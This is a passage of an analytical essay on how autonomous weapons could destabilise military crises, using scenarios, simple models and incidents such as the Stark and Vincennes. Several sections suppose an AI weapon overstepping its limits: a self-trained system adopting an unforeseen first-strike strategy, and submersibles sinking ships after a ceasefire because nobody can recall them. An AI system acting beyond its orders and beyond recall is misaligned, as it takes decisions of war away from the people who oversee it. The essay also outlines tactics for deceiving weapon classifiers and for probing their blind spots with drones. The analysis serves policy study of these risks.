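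Autonomous weapons may also add to the risk indirectly, because leaders who risk losing only machines may order patrols they would not have sent pilots on. Both sides in the scenario respond to the collision by sending more uncrewed and autonomous aircraft. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each effect. If uncrewed patrols triple the number of incidents and halve the chance that each one escalates, the overall risk rises by half.

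Leys argues that people are readier to fight if they believe their country has been attacked illegally, and less ready if they think their own leaders are breaking the law. He cites January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. The United States did not strike back. Leys thinks doubts about the legality of killing Soleimani contributed to this restraint, although he admits that their exact role is unknowable. The missiles killed nobody, which may explain the restraint at least as well.

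### Have accidents started wars?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known instances of accidental war, and that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. They cite the political scientist Dan Reiter on whether crises can withstand unintended escalation. Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it expects to be attacked, almost never happen. If he is right, governments rarely act on the fear of attack that makes a crisis unstable, and a single unwise shot is unlikely to make them do so.

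This is probably the most important reply to the argument, because it concerns what governments have done rather than what they might do. It suggests that the last step, the choice to respond with force, is usually weak. A government that has lost a drone can protest, impose sanctions or shoot down a drone in return, and it can take days to decide.

The record offers only limited reassurance about autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues' claim covers accidents but not inadvertent escalation, and a shot by a weapon that followed its instructions is closer to the latter. The good record is also partly a result of precautions, since nuclear-armed states spent heavily on preventing unintended escalation, so it does not show that states could do without them.

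Many of the famous near misses ended before anyone fired. Altmann and Sauer recall false signs of nuclear attack caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and by training tapes mistakenly loaded into a warning system. People checked and found the errors. They had 10 to 30 minutes if the supposed attack was by ballistic missile, and hours if it was by bomber. These cases are good evidence that people with time to think will doubt an alarm, but weaker evidence about what happens after a weapon has acted on one.

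The absence of accidental wars also does not mean that the risk from each accident is zero. If 100 serious military accidents between rivals had all ended without war, a risk of up to about 3% per accident would still be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. A 3% risk would be tolerable if such accidents happened once a decade, but alarming if large fleets of autonomous weapons made them monthly, because the chance of at least one war within two years would then be about 52%.

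### False alarms that people trust, and false alarms that someone arranges

Leys describes four ways a weapon could come to fire unwisely. The simplest is a false alarm that nobody questions. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human approval, so it would act on the false alarm immediately. A human supervisor may not help much, because the attack may seem to be arriving too fast for her to assess it herself, or she may trust the machine more than her own judgement. Militaries have reasons to encourage that trust, since a crew that hesitates over every warning could lose its ship to a real missile. Leys gives the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq as an example of the danger, and asks what would have happened if a battery on a disputed border had made the same mistake about a rival's routine air patrol.

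Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. If a weapon's supervisor behaved the same way, missing events would lead to hold-fire errors, and following wrong advice would lead to firing errors.

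Automation could also help people catch false alarms. Horowitz notes that software which recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to consider whether the warning was real. This adds protection against a false alarm only if the military gives the extra time to a person instead of using it to fire sooner.

Someone may also cause the false alarm deliberately. An opponent could feed an autonomous weapon misleading information so that it fires first, and then claim to be the victim. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could deceive either side's weapons in the same way. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that widely used neural networks could misclassify false data with high confidence, and that training could reduce this weakness but not remove it.

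Deception makes a weapon's false-alarm rate an unreliable basis for setting its firing threshold. A rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless contacts happen to resemble attackers. Someone who knows what the weapon responds to can create that resemblance deliberately, and will choose the worst moment, such as the eve of a settlement. The deceiver may lose whatever the weapon hits and will look like the aggressor if the trick is discovered, though a third party takes less of that risk. If the weapon destroys itself in the strike, the evidence of the trick may disappear with it, and the deceived government will struggle to prove its innocence.

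### The submersible that nobody could recall

Much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that they can fight without communication links, which are an obvious target in a war. But a weapon without these links may keep fighting when it is supposed to stop, because it cannot receive the order. Leys compares this problem to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, when British and American soldiers fought because they did not know that negotiators had already signed a peace treaty.

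One of his 2018 scenarios is a modern version. During tension in the South China Sea, an autonomous American aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it pre-emptively. The clash destroys both machines, so neither side can recover the data that would explain it, and each accuses the other of starting the war that follows. In the first days of the war, the two countries destroy many of each other's communications satellites and command networks in the Pacific. Before losing contact with a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles, the United States orders them to patrol the South China Sea and sink any Chinese naval ship they meet.

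Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire so that the two sides can negotiate. One of the submersibles, which has not received word of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Straits of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they have rebuilt their satellite network, and China breaks off the talks.

The submersible correctly identified a Chinese warship and carried out its orders, so better target recognition would not have changed the outcome. The orders had become wrong because of an event the submersible could not detect.

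Leys explains the damage using an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining under the threat of force, that a threat works only if it comes with a credible assurance. "Stop or we will sink your ships" gives China a reason to stop only if stopping will keep its ships afloat. Once the submersibles sink ships whether or not China observes the ceasefire, the United States can no longer credibly offer that assurance, and observing the ceasefire does not make China's ships any safer from the submersibles.

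Claiming an accident does not repair this, so the way to de-escalate in the Turkish scenario is not available here. If Chinese leaders disbelieve the American explanation, they will conclude that the United States broke the ceasefire on purpose. The more convincing they find it, the clearer it will be to them that the United States cannot keep its word while its satellites are down and that another ship may sink tomorrow.

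The talks did not have to collapse, though. After New Orleans the peace held, and both governments could understand that news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. Isolated Japanese soldiers went on fighting for years after 1945, but as Leys says, they were essentially harmless and did not make Japan's surrender less believable. American officials might have saved the ceasefire by disclosing the problem before they signed it. China could then have kept its ships out of the patrol area, and a sinking there would not have broken a promise. But disclosure would have revealed the location of some of the Americans' most secret weapons while the war might still resume. A timer that shut the submersibles down after ten days would also have prevented the attack, but it would have disarmed them in the middle of a war if no ceasefire had come.

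People out of contact can make the same mistake. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to surface. Its officers had heard nothing from their superiors for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. According to Leys, they had authority to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. A person can doubt the evidence without anyone having to foresee and program that doubt, but the outcome on the B-59 depended heavily on which officer was aboard.

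A government might even give up control of a weapon deliberately, because a threat is more believable when nobody can withdraw it. Leys considers autonomous weapons in South Korea programmed to strike the North if enough of its troops cross the border, and to accept no American orders once a strike has been triggered. South Korea could then rely on American involvement in a war. But a software fault or a large military exercise could set the weapons off and start a war when the North had not attacked.

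### Could two sides' weapons start a "flash war"?

The remaining route involves autonomous weapons on both sides, and Altmann and Sauer argue it most fully. They imagine a severe crisis in which two states have deployed swarms (large groups of small drones that coordinate their own movements) close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. It may have to evade or shoot back, since a swarm that waits could be destroyed before it fires. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple fault might then start an exchange of fire. Neither military can test for this in advance, because each would need its rival's software.

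Altmann and Sauer also see a stronger temptation to attack on purpose. Drones keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger and can be cheap, and a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop. They accept that none of these features is radically new, but argue that in combination they give an advantage to whichever side strikes first, which makes a crisis unstable. This claim needs different evidence from the one about runaway software. Runaway software would be a danger even if both governments wanted peace, whereas the advantage of striking first depends on how well swarms perform against defences. Altmann and Sauer wrote that it was still unclear how the contest between drones and countermeasures would turn out.

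Both writers belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots, and their article argues for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Yet they say the mechanisms they describe would not operate against an adversary that has no autonomous weapons. This concedes too much, because although a loop between two sides' software requires both sides to have such weapons, a single autonomous aircraft could shoot down a piloted fighter because of a false alarm.

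Their main evidence that such loops occur comes from commerce. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 computerised trading played an essential role in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange. Leys, who uses the same two examples, says the Dow Jones index fell by around 10% within minutes. The term "flash war" extends the comparison to weapons.

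The market evidence shows that competitors' programs can push each other to results none of their owners wanted before anyone intervenes, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do this. Trading programs are designed to react to one another all day, whereas two patrols may never come within range, and their owners may have programmed them not to return fire.

In a simple model of escalation, state A's weapons answer each incoming shot with an average of *a* shots, and state B's answer each with *b*. If A fires once by mistake, B fires *b* shots, A then fires *ab*, and so on. The exchange grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, A's fire doubles each round and would pass 1,000 shots in the tenth if the ammunition lasted. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.4, the exchange ends after an average of five shots from A and two from B.

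Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast, and one of them halted the crash in 2010. Altmann and Sauer point out that an authority above the traders can impose such rules, while no comparable authority exists above states. In the model, however, either state can stop the loop alone by making its own weapons slow to return fire. But that state may then receive more shots than it fires, as in the second example, where B fires two and receives five. A navy that expects to lose its drones that way will be tempted to raise *b*, especially since it does not know its rival's *a*.

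Some militaries may not know their own figure either. Leys cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. It beat a version trained on human games by 100 games to none, using strategies that experts had not seen before. A weapon trained similarly might adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders never foresaw. They could try to prevent this with fixed rules, but Leys argues a more adaptable weapon would easily beat a perfectly predictable one. He also doubts the uncertainty will shrink with experience, because lessons from two old systems may not apply to their replacements.

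The analogy is weakest where a clash becomes a war. The two patrols might destroy each other in a minute, but they would then be out of ammunition, and governments would decide what happened next unless they had also automated the missile forces and bases behind the patrols. The market cases therefore support the fear of a flash skirmish better than the fear of a flash war. Even a skirmish would do more harm than a wrong price. Nobody bought the $23.7 million textbook, and one of the sellers eventually corrected the price, but a missile does its damage before anybody can correct the program that fired it. Afterward, leaders would have dozens of wrecks to explain, perhaps no surviving records, and very little idea who had started the skirmish.

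### Will militaries be too cautious to field such weapons?

All these dangers depend on someone deploying the weapons in a crisis. Horowitz questions that assumption, arguing that many predictions of disaster require militaries to behave foolishly. Militaries want systems that work and they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Uncertainty about AI might therefore lead them to use it less, or to keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions. He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, and he says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

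He expects the answer to change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to think it works better than it does, and automation bias is at its worst. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their expectations come closer to its real performance. The most dangerous period is when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before they have fixed its serious faults. If he is right, a firing error might make later ones less likely, because both sides would lose confidence in their weapons and withdraw some of them, but this would help only if the first error did not start a war.

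Horowitz's reply is strongest for states that feel secure. He argues that a country has little reason to take chances with AI if it is confident that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, but that a country afraid of losing those forces may accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed. Authoritarian leaders who distrust their own officers may also prefer machines.

This argument is weaker for the aircraft over the islands. Horowitz says trust matters much more for systems that can launch nuclear weapons than for ordinary ones. A patrol drone with two missiles will not receive the same scrutiny. Scharre also thought it plausible that militaries would send out such aircraft when tensions were high. Caution may also depend on what a rival does. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would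 delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He acknowledged that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the Pentagon had not fully worked out what it would do in that case.

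## How could a weapon that holds fire make a crisis less stable?

Now suppose the drone over the islands is armed, and it shoots down the piloted fighter while the autonomous aircraft alongside holds fire. A pilot has died because of a hold-fire error, and the error may do further harm because others now know, or think they know, how the aircraft behaves. An opponent that expects no resistance may attack again. The owner may strike first next time, or let more weapons fire on weaker evidence. An ally that relies on such aircraft may look for other protection.

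Writers on autonomous weapons mention these dangers mostly in passing. The fuller versions of the argument are about nuclear weapons and date from the Cold War, when American strategists worried that a radar would miss a bomber or that an order to retaliate would never get through. The case that missed attacks destabilise a crisis therefore rests mainly on arithmetic and on analogy with nuclear weapons.

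### How often can a defence miss and still deter?

Consider a government that is thinking of attacking. It gains G if the defending weapon holds fire, which it expects to happen with probability q, and loses L if the weapon fires. If it leaves things as they are, it gains and loses nothing. The expected result of an attack is qG − (1 − q)L, so attacking pays only if

qG > (1 − q)L, or, rearranged, q > L/(G + L).

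With G = 1 and L = 4, q must exceed 0.8 for an attacker to expect a gain. A weapon that misses 5% of attacks leaves the attacker with an expected loss of 3.75. Even the strict crisis setting worked out earlier, which would miss about 62% of attacks, leaves an expected loss of 0.9, so a defence that misses many attacks can still deter.

An attacker with less to lose is harder to deter. A government that sends cheap drones instead of pilots might lose only 0.25 when the defence fires. Attacking is then worthwhile once q exceeds 0.2, so the setting that misses 62% of attacks no longer deters it. The right threshold for a crisis, when real attacks are rare, may therefore deter a piloted raid but not an uncrewed one.

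An average miss rate also understates how often a weapon will miss attacks by an enemy that knows its flaws. Suppose a weapon misses 5% of attacks because it fails whenever the attacker approaches low over breaking waves, which is possible one day in twenty. An attacker that knows about the flaw can raise q from 0.05 to nearly 1 by waiting for rough weather.

An attacker may even be able to make the weapon hold fire. If the software does so whenever it cannot classify an object, an attacker has a reason to make its drones look unfamiliar. Odd paint or a false wing might be enough, but the attacker would want to test the trick first.

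An opponent can sometimes test for a blind spot with few losses. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the weapon is blind to a particular approach, and flies unarmed drones along it to find out. Suppose also that a weapon without the blind spot would fire on half of these passes. After five passes without a shot, the opponent should put the chance of a blind spot at 78%, and after six at 88%. If an attack is worthwhile only when q exceeds 0.8, six passes without a shot are enough. The opponent will have lost no drones if the blind spot exists, and probably one if it does not.

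This inference depends on a sound weapon sometimes shooting at harmless drones. If it would recognise the probes as harmless and let them all pass, the opponent learns nothing from six passes without fire, and the estimate should stay at 10%. But an opponent that does not know this may conclude that the weapon cannot see the drones. The owner can correct that impression without firing, for example by having the aircraft turn towards each drone or send it a radio warning.

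### Schelling and the fear of surprise attack

A government that doubts its own defences also has a reason to strike first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival will attack, an attack that gets through would cause a loss of 100 units, and striking first would cause a loss of 20. If the defence misses 5% of attacks, the expected loss from waiting is 1.5. If it misses 80%, the expected loss is 24, which is more than the loss from striking first, so even a government that never wanted a war might start one. The rival can do the same calculation and conclude that it should move sooner.

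Schelling analysed this predicament in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper, and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he fears the other fears the same of him, and so on.

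Schelling asked whether this fear would feed on itself if both people calculated coolly. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also assumed each side has a known probability of attacking through irrationality or accident. A rational player should then strike first only if the other side's probability exceeds 1 − *h*. With *h* = 0.5, the limit is 50%. If both probabilities are 20%, restraint is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. If either probability passes 50%, both attack. In this model, the fear either makes no difference or causes a war, rather than building gradually.

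The gradual spiral returns once each side depends on an imperfect warning system. In Schelling's example, the system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so nobody responds, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke an accidental attack. Reducing one error increases the other, as before, so a government that becomes more afraid of attack will retaliate on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

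Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half of any increase in the other's chance of attacking. If something raises one side's chance by 3 percentage points, the feedback will bring the total rise to 4 points for that side and 2 for the other. If each side instead responds to any increase with a larger one, both chances keep rising. Schelling noted that a government may also respond by becoming more careful. If its rival's warning system gets better at detecting an attack, attacking by mistake would have worse consequences, which gives the government a reason for caution.

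The same model gives the best theoretical support for worrying about missed attacks. Let R be the probability that a warning system identifies a real attack. A surprise attack then succeeds with probability 1 − R, and it is worth more than peace if *h*(1 − R) exceeds 1, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack and peace is worth 1. If *h* is 2, attacking is worth more than peace when the system misses more than half of attacks. If *h* is 5, the threshold falls to a fifth. This is the deterrence calculation above with G = *h* − 1 and L = 1, because an attacker gives up a peace worth 1.

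Two rivals cannot always make themselves safer by switching off their alarms. If a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, each side needs some warning to make attacking it unprofitable, and must accept some risk of false alarms to get that warning. A government can even benefit when its rival's defences improve, and Schelling suggested that the richer side might prefer to pay for the improvement.

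However, Schelling suggested the opposite in a footnote, where he supposed that the burglar's ammunition might be wet and that the householder might know it. He wrote that a known chance of failing to shoot would "apparently" be stabilising, because it gives the other person less to fear.

Both conclusions can be right because the aircraft over the islands threatens the rival and also protects the fighter, and the chance that it will wrongly hold fire reduces both the threat and the protection. A reputation for holding fire should calm a rival that is considering an attack out of fear, but tempt one that wants the islands. Much of the dispute about hold-fire errors is therefore about why the opponent would attack, which governments in a crisis often misjudge.

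Schelling modelled all-out war, which he distinguished from "a border scrape". In his model, a false alarm launches an attack that may win or lose the war. An autonomous patrol carries a few missiles, and its owner may have days to decide what to do after it fires or fails to fire. The feedback could still occur between patrols, but it need not end in war.

### "Always" and "never"

American nuclear planners faced a similar choice. Nautilus Institute's essay on nuclear command and control, *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with identifying the always/never problem. Leaders want nuclear weapons to be usable whenever they choose to use them, and never used otherwise. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that many measures serving one aim put the other at risk. They add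 that a further demand, for unusually strict civilian control, could make the dilemma worse.

One answer was pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This protects against an attack that kills the president or cuts communications before anyone can give the order. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957 and wrote parts of them himself. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch. According to Feaver and Geers, pre-delegation favours "always" over "never" and weakens civilian control.

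In this historical example, a government feared failing to respond and gave more people the power to fire. The same fear also encouraged some to consider striking first. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses a recognised red line. The Nautilus Institute essay warns that states that cannot risk their force failing when they need it may change their command arrangements during a crisis. That would loosen control when a mistake could do the most harm.

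The parallel with autonomous weapons is imperfect. The "always" demand is that a weapon be available when someone with authority wants to use it, but an autonomous aircraft may hold fire when nobody has given it an order. The "never" demand rules out accidental and unauthorised use, but a lawful and unwise shot may be neither. A weapon could therefore meet both demands and still start a fight that its government did not want.

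Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons. Nuclear-armed air-defence missiles had only a short time to work, and they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, which would have created less pressure to escalate than an explosion on enemy soil. This argument works well for a gun that stops missiles just before they reach a ship. It is less convincing for an aircraft over islands that two states claim, because each state would say the shot was in its own airspace.

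They also observe that military officers may want to fire to save their forces, while civilian leaders may prefer to lose those forces if that prevents escalation. An admiral and a head of government could therefore disagree about whether the same missed attack was an error.

### Robots in place of tripwire troops

An ally may have doubts even about a machine that never misses. American soldiers in South Korea serve partly as a tripwire. In this view, there are too few of them to stop a full invasion, but an invader would have to kill some of them, and an American president would then find it very hard to stay out of the war.

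According to Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, such a force costs money and puts lives at risk from the day it arrives, and it makes backing down later more politically damaging. Suppose a president judges that fighting for the ally would leave the United States 2 units worse off than staying out. A promise to fight is then hard to believe. If staying out after the deaths of American soldiers would carry a political penalty of 3 units, fighting becomes the better choice, and an invader should expect the president to fight. If the invader has destroyed only machines, and the penalty for staying out is 0.5, the president stays out.

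In another scenario, Leys imagines a congressional report that recommends using autonomous sentries to replace the American soldiers on the border. Doves like the reduced risk to soldiers, and hawks believe that the machines will fight at least as well. South Korea welcomes the sentries but objects to losing the soldiers. Even if the hawks are right about the machines, the American commitment becomes less believable, and South Korea may respond by building up its own forces, possibly including autonomous or nuclear weapons.

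Sterbenz and Trager reach a similar conclusion about opponents that can do serious damage in return. Deploying cheap machines does little to show that a state is willing to endure a terrible war, so they expect risking soldiers' lives to become an increasingly powerful signal. Deploying machines may be a strong enough signal against a much weaker opponent, because the war would do the deploying state little harm. The Korean case is of the first kind, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

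Leys considers two remedies. The first is the automatic strike described earlier, which would remove any doubt about whether the president would act but could start a war by mistake. The second is to keep the soldiers and add the machines beside them, which he thinks might slightly strengthen the commitment. But commanders who want money for new weapons have a reason to exaggerate what the machines can do, and that exaggeration makes the soldiers look unnecessary.

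Schelling's account of tripwires suggests that such a drastic guarantee is unnecessary. In his view, a tripwire can do something between setting off a war and failing completely. He saw the forces defending Europe as a series of tripwires, each of which raised the chance of a general war as an attacker advanced. A tripwire that might fail can still deter if the possible war is bad enough. For example, if invading is worth 1 to the attacker when no war follows and −99 when one does, the attacker gains from invading only if it is more than 99% sure that no war will follow.

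### Automatic nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to guard against the most serious kind of missed attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone switched the system on, sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If they detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

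Schwartz and Horowitz cite Lowther and McGiffin, who called in 2019 for an American version. An enemy facing such a system would know that it could not escape retaliation by killing the president before anyone gave the order. Sterbenz and Trager likewise suggest that credible deterrence may require weapons that can act after their government has been destroyed. Horowitz and colleagues add that states might try to coerce a rival by automating their launch procedures or threatening to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz later tested this idea in survey experiments.

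The opposite approach is to make sure that a government can safely wait. The United States can already launch while under attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces and perhaps its president. Winnefeld (2019) argues that an option to respond later would make everyone safer. A government that can retaliate after an attack does not have to launch on the basis of an alarm.

The nuclear case is a poor guide to the aircraft over the islands. Dead Hand waited for a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The aircraft has to identify an attack before the attack hits, using signs that harmless drones also produce. It also fires by itself, whereas Dead Hand left the launch to an official who might refuse.

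The two weapons also guard against different losses. A successful nuclear first strike could leave a country unable to retaliate at all, but a government that loses a patrol still has its navy and can decide how to use it. The danger of missing a nuclear attack might justify hardened bunkers and missile submarines, but it does little to justify setting a replaceable aircraft to fire on slight evidence of an attack.

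### When can a government afford to miss an attack?

A government can often let a machine be attacked first, because nobody dies if the drone destroys the autonomous aircraft and leaves the fighter alone. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a magazine article about nuclear forces, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. The same reasoning favours large numbers of cheap patrol aircraft. A navy that would still have fifty after losing five has little need to let any of them shoot on doubtful evidence.

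Holding fire also usually leaves more choices for later. A government can respond tomorrow to an attack that its weapon missed today, but it cannot take back a missile. The deterrence calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the government will retaliate for every attack, whether or not the weapon fired, at a cost K to the attacker. Attacking then pays only if

q > (L + K)/(G + L).

If K is at least as large as G, the right-hand side is at least 1, so an attacker never gains by attacking, even if the weapon always holds fire. The government's own response is then enough to deter an attack, and the weapon's failures to fire matter much less.

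This depends on the attacker expecting a response. A response may not come if the attacker can deny that the drone was its own, or if each attack is too small to justify retaliation. Retaliation can also start the escalation that holding fire was supposed to avoid.

A miss may make a crisis less stable even if the weapon's owner never notices it. For example, the drone might lock on to the fighter and then break off without the autonomous aircraft registering the threat. If the fighter's government never finds out, it has no reason for anger, but it also has no reason to fix the weakness. The drone's operators know that the aircraft failed to react, and they may be tempted to exploit this.

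The case for waiting is much weaker when the weapon guards a crewed ship. In the firing rule from earlier, p > (F + E)/(F + M), suppose F is 90 and E, the harm from escalation, is 50. If a missed attack would destroy only the weapon itself (M = 10), the weapon should never fire, because the threshold is 1.4 and p cannot exceed 1. If a missed attack could sink a ship (M = 1,000), the weapon should fire once p exceeds about 0.13.

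Waiting leaves a government with fewer choices once sailors have died. Leys observes that an American leader who failed to respond to a service member's death could face political disaster. And if an attack that the weapon failed to stop destroys the radar or command post needed to organise a response, the government may be unable to respond.

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* uses the Taiwan Strait to defend looser firing rules for autonomous weapons. Holding fire there could lead to the loss of American ships and sailors, because missiles arrive faster than any operator can react. But the article assumes a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic, where the weapon is allowed to treat certain warships as hostile. In a crisis, a Chinese warship in the strait is probably not attacking anyone, and a weapon that treated it as hostile could start the war it was meant to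 prevent. The danger to the crew justifies acting on weaker evidence that an attack has begun, but a ship's nationality alone is not evidence of an attack.

### How one missed attack can lead to later wrongful shots

A failure to fire may do most of its damage through the owner's reaction. After the fighter's pilot dies, the commander will have to explain why an armed aircraft did not fire. The easiest remedy is to lower the firing threshold on the remaining aircraft, which makes them more likely to shoot down something harmless. On this compensation argument, hold-fire errors destabilise a crisis by causing firing errors. Schelling's model contains the same mechanism, since a government in the model accepts more false alarms as it becomes more afraid of attack.

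This trade-off can be a bad one. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is an attack, and the commander moves the original sensor from the setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless contacts to the one that flags 1%. For every 1,000 contacts, the patrol will stop an average of 0.95 attacks instead of 0.81, but it will shoot about ten harmless contacts instead of one. That is more than 60 extra wrongful shots for each additional attack stopped.

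Some adjustment may be sensible, however, because a missed attack is also evidence that the rival has started attacking. Suppose the commander now puts the base rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If F = 90 and M = 10, and shots cause no harm through escalation, the best setting would miss about 39% of attacks instead of 62%, and would wrongly flag about 1 harmless contact in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. So even a tenfold rise in the base rate would justify a much smaller change than a move to 1%. The danger is overcorrection, which is likely when a commander has just lost a pilot and nobody has yet counted the harmless drones the patrol let pass.

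The rival will probably notice that the patrol has become quicker to shoot, and may lower its own thresholds for firing. Schelling compared rivals in this position to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building, who would both be safer if each were slightly slower to fire. But they would struggle to enforce an agreement to fire more slowly, because neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure before firing. Software makes enforcement harder, since an engineer can change a threshold without visibly changing the aircraft.

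Commanders may also raise the threshold for firing after a wrongful shot, and so miss later attacks. Each error can therefore lead to the other, but it doesn't follow from the argument that missed attacks are worse. A commander could also respond to a missed attack without lowering the threshold, by moving the fighter further away or putting a person in charge of firing. Two American warships in the Persian Gulf are an obvious case to examine. The *Stark* did not fire at the Iraqi jet that hit it with missiles in 1987, and the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner the following year.

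## What do past incidents with automated weapons show?

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's oil trade, and the United States was officially neutral. An Iraqi jet flew down the Gulf, turned towards the ship and fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. Both hit, killing 37 sailors.

The crew of the *Stark* had known about the jet for most of an hour. Iraqi pilots hunting for tankers often flew that route and had never attacked an American warship, so the officers on watch expected this pilot to fly past. By the time they radioed a warning, the first missile was probably already in the air. The ship carried an automatic Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby. Switching it on might not have stopped the missiles, because the gun sat towards the stern and the ship would have had to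 turn to give it a clear shot ahead.

The ship also had a receiver that could sound an alarm when it picked up a missile's radar. House Armed Services Committee staff, who investigated the attack in 1987, reported that the receiver's operator had switched off the sound because too many other signals were setting off the alarm.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the navy's formal investigation, concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the *Stark* to defend itself before it was hit. Force would have been permissible and holding back did great harm, so this was a hold-fire error, though it was made by the crew rather than the gun.

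Iraq apologised, said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker, and later paid about $27 million in compensation for the dead. The United States did not retaliate. It regarded Iran as the greater threat and had little wish to fight Iraq, and the apology made it easier to avoid doing so. It went ahead with a plan to escort Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf.

### The *Vincennes*

Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

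The cruiser's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and engage them automatically, but Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire and his crew launched the missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft correctly. It was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew checked a timetable but overlooked the flight. As the aircraft came closer, men in the control room called out that it was descending towards them.

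Fogarty attributed much of this to stress and to an unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected. He also judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's display. This finding counts against the view that a person is always the safeguard, but it does not show that Aegis would have held fire if the crew had left the choice to it. The airliner was flying roughly towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings, most of which were sent on a military frequency it could not receive. Aegis would have fired under a rule based on course and silence, but not under one that gave enough weight to the airliner's climb and civilian code.

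This shot was a misidentification, but Iran had little doubt that it was deliberate. Even so, Iran did not retaliate openly. Two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think the shooting helped to persuade its leaders that the United States would stop at nothing. Iran had also been losing ground for months, which was probably reason enough to accept. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the December 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie as revenge, but a Scottish court eventually convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. An injured state can retaliate late and deny it, so a government that doesn't immediately respond with force hasn't necessarily let the matter go.

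### Did the *Stark* help to cause the *Vincennes*?

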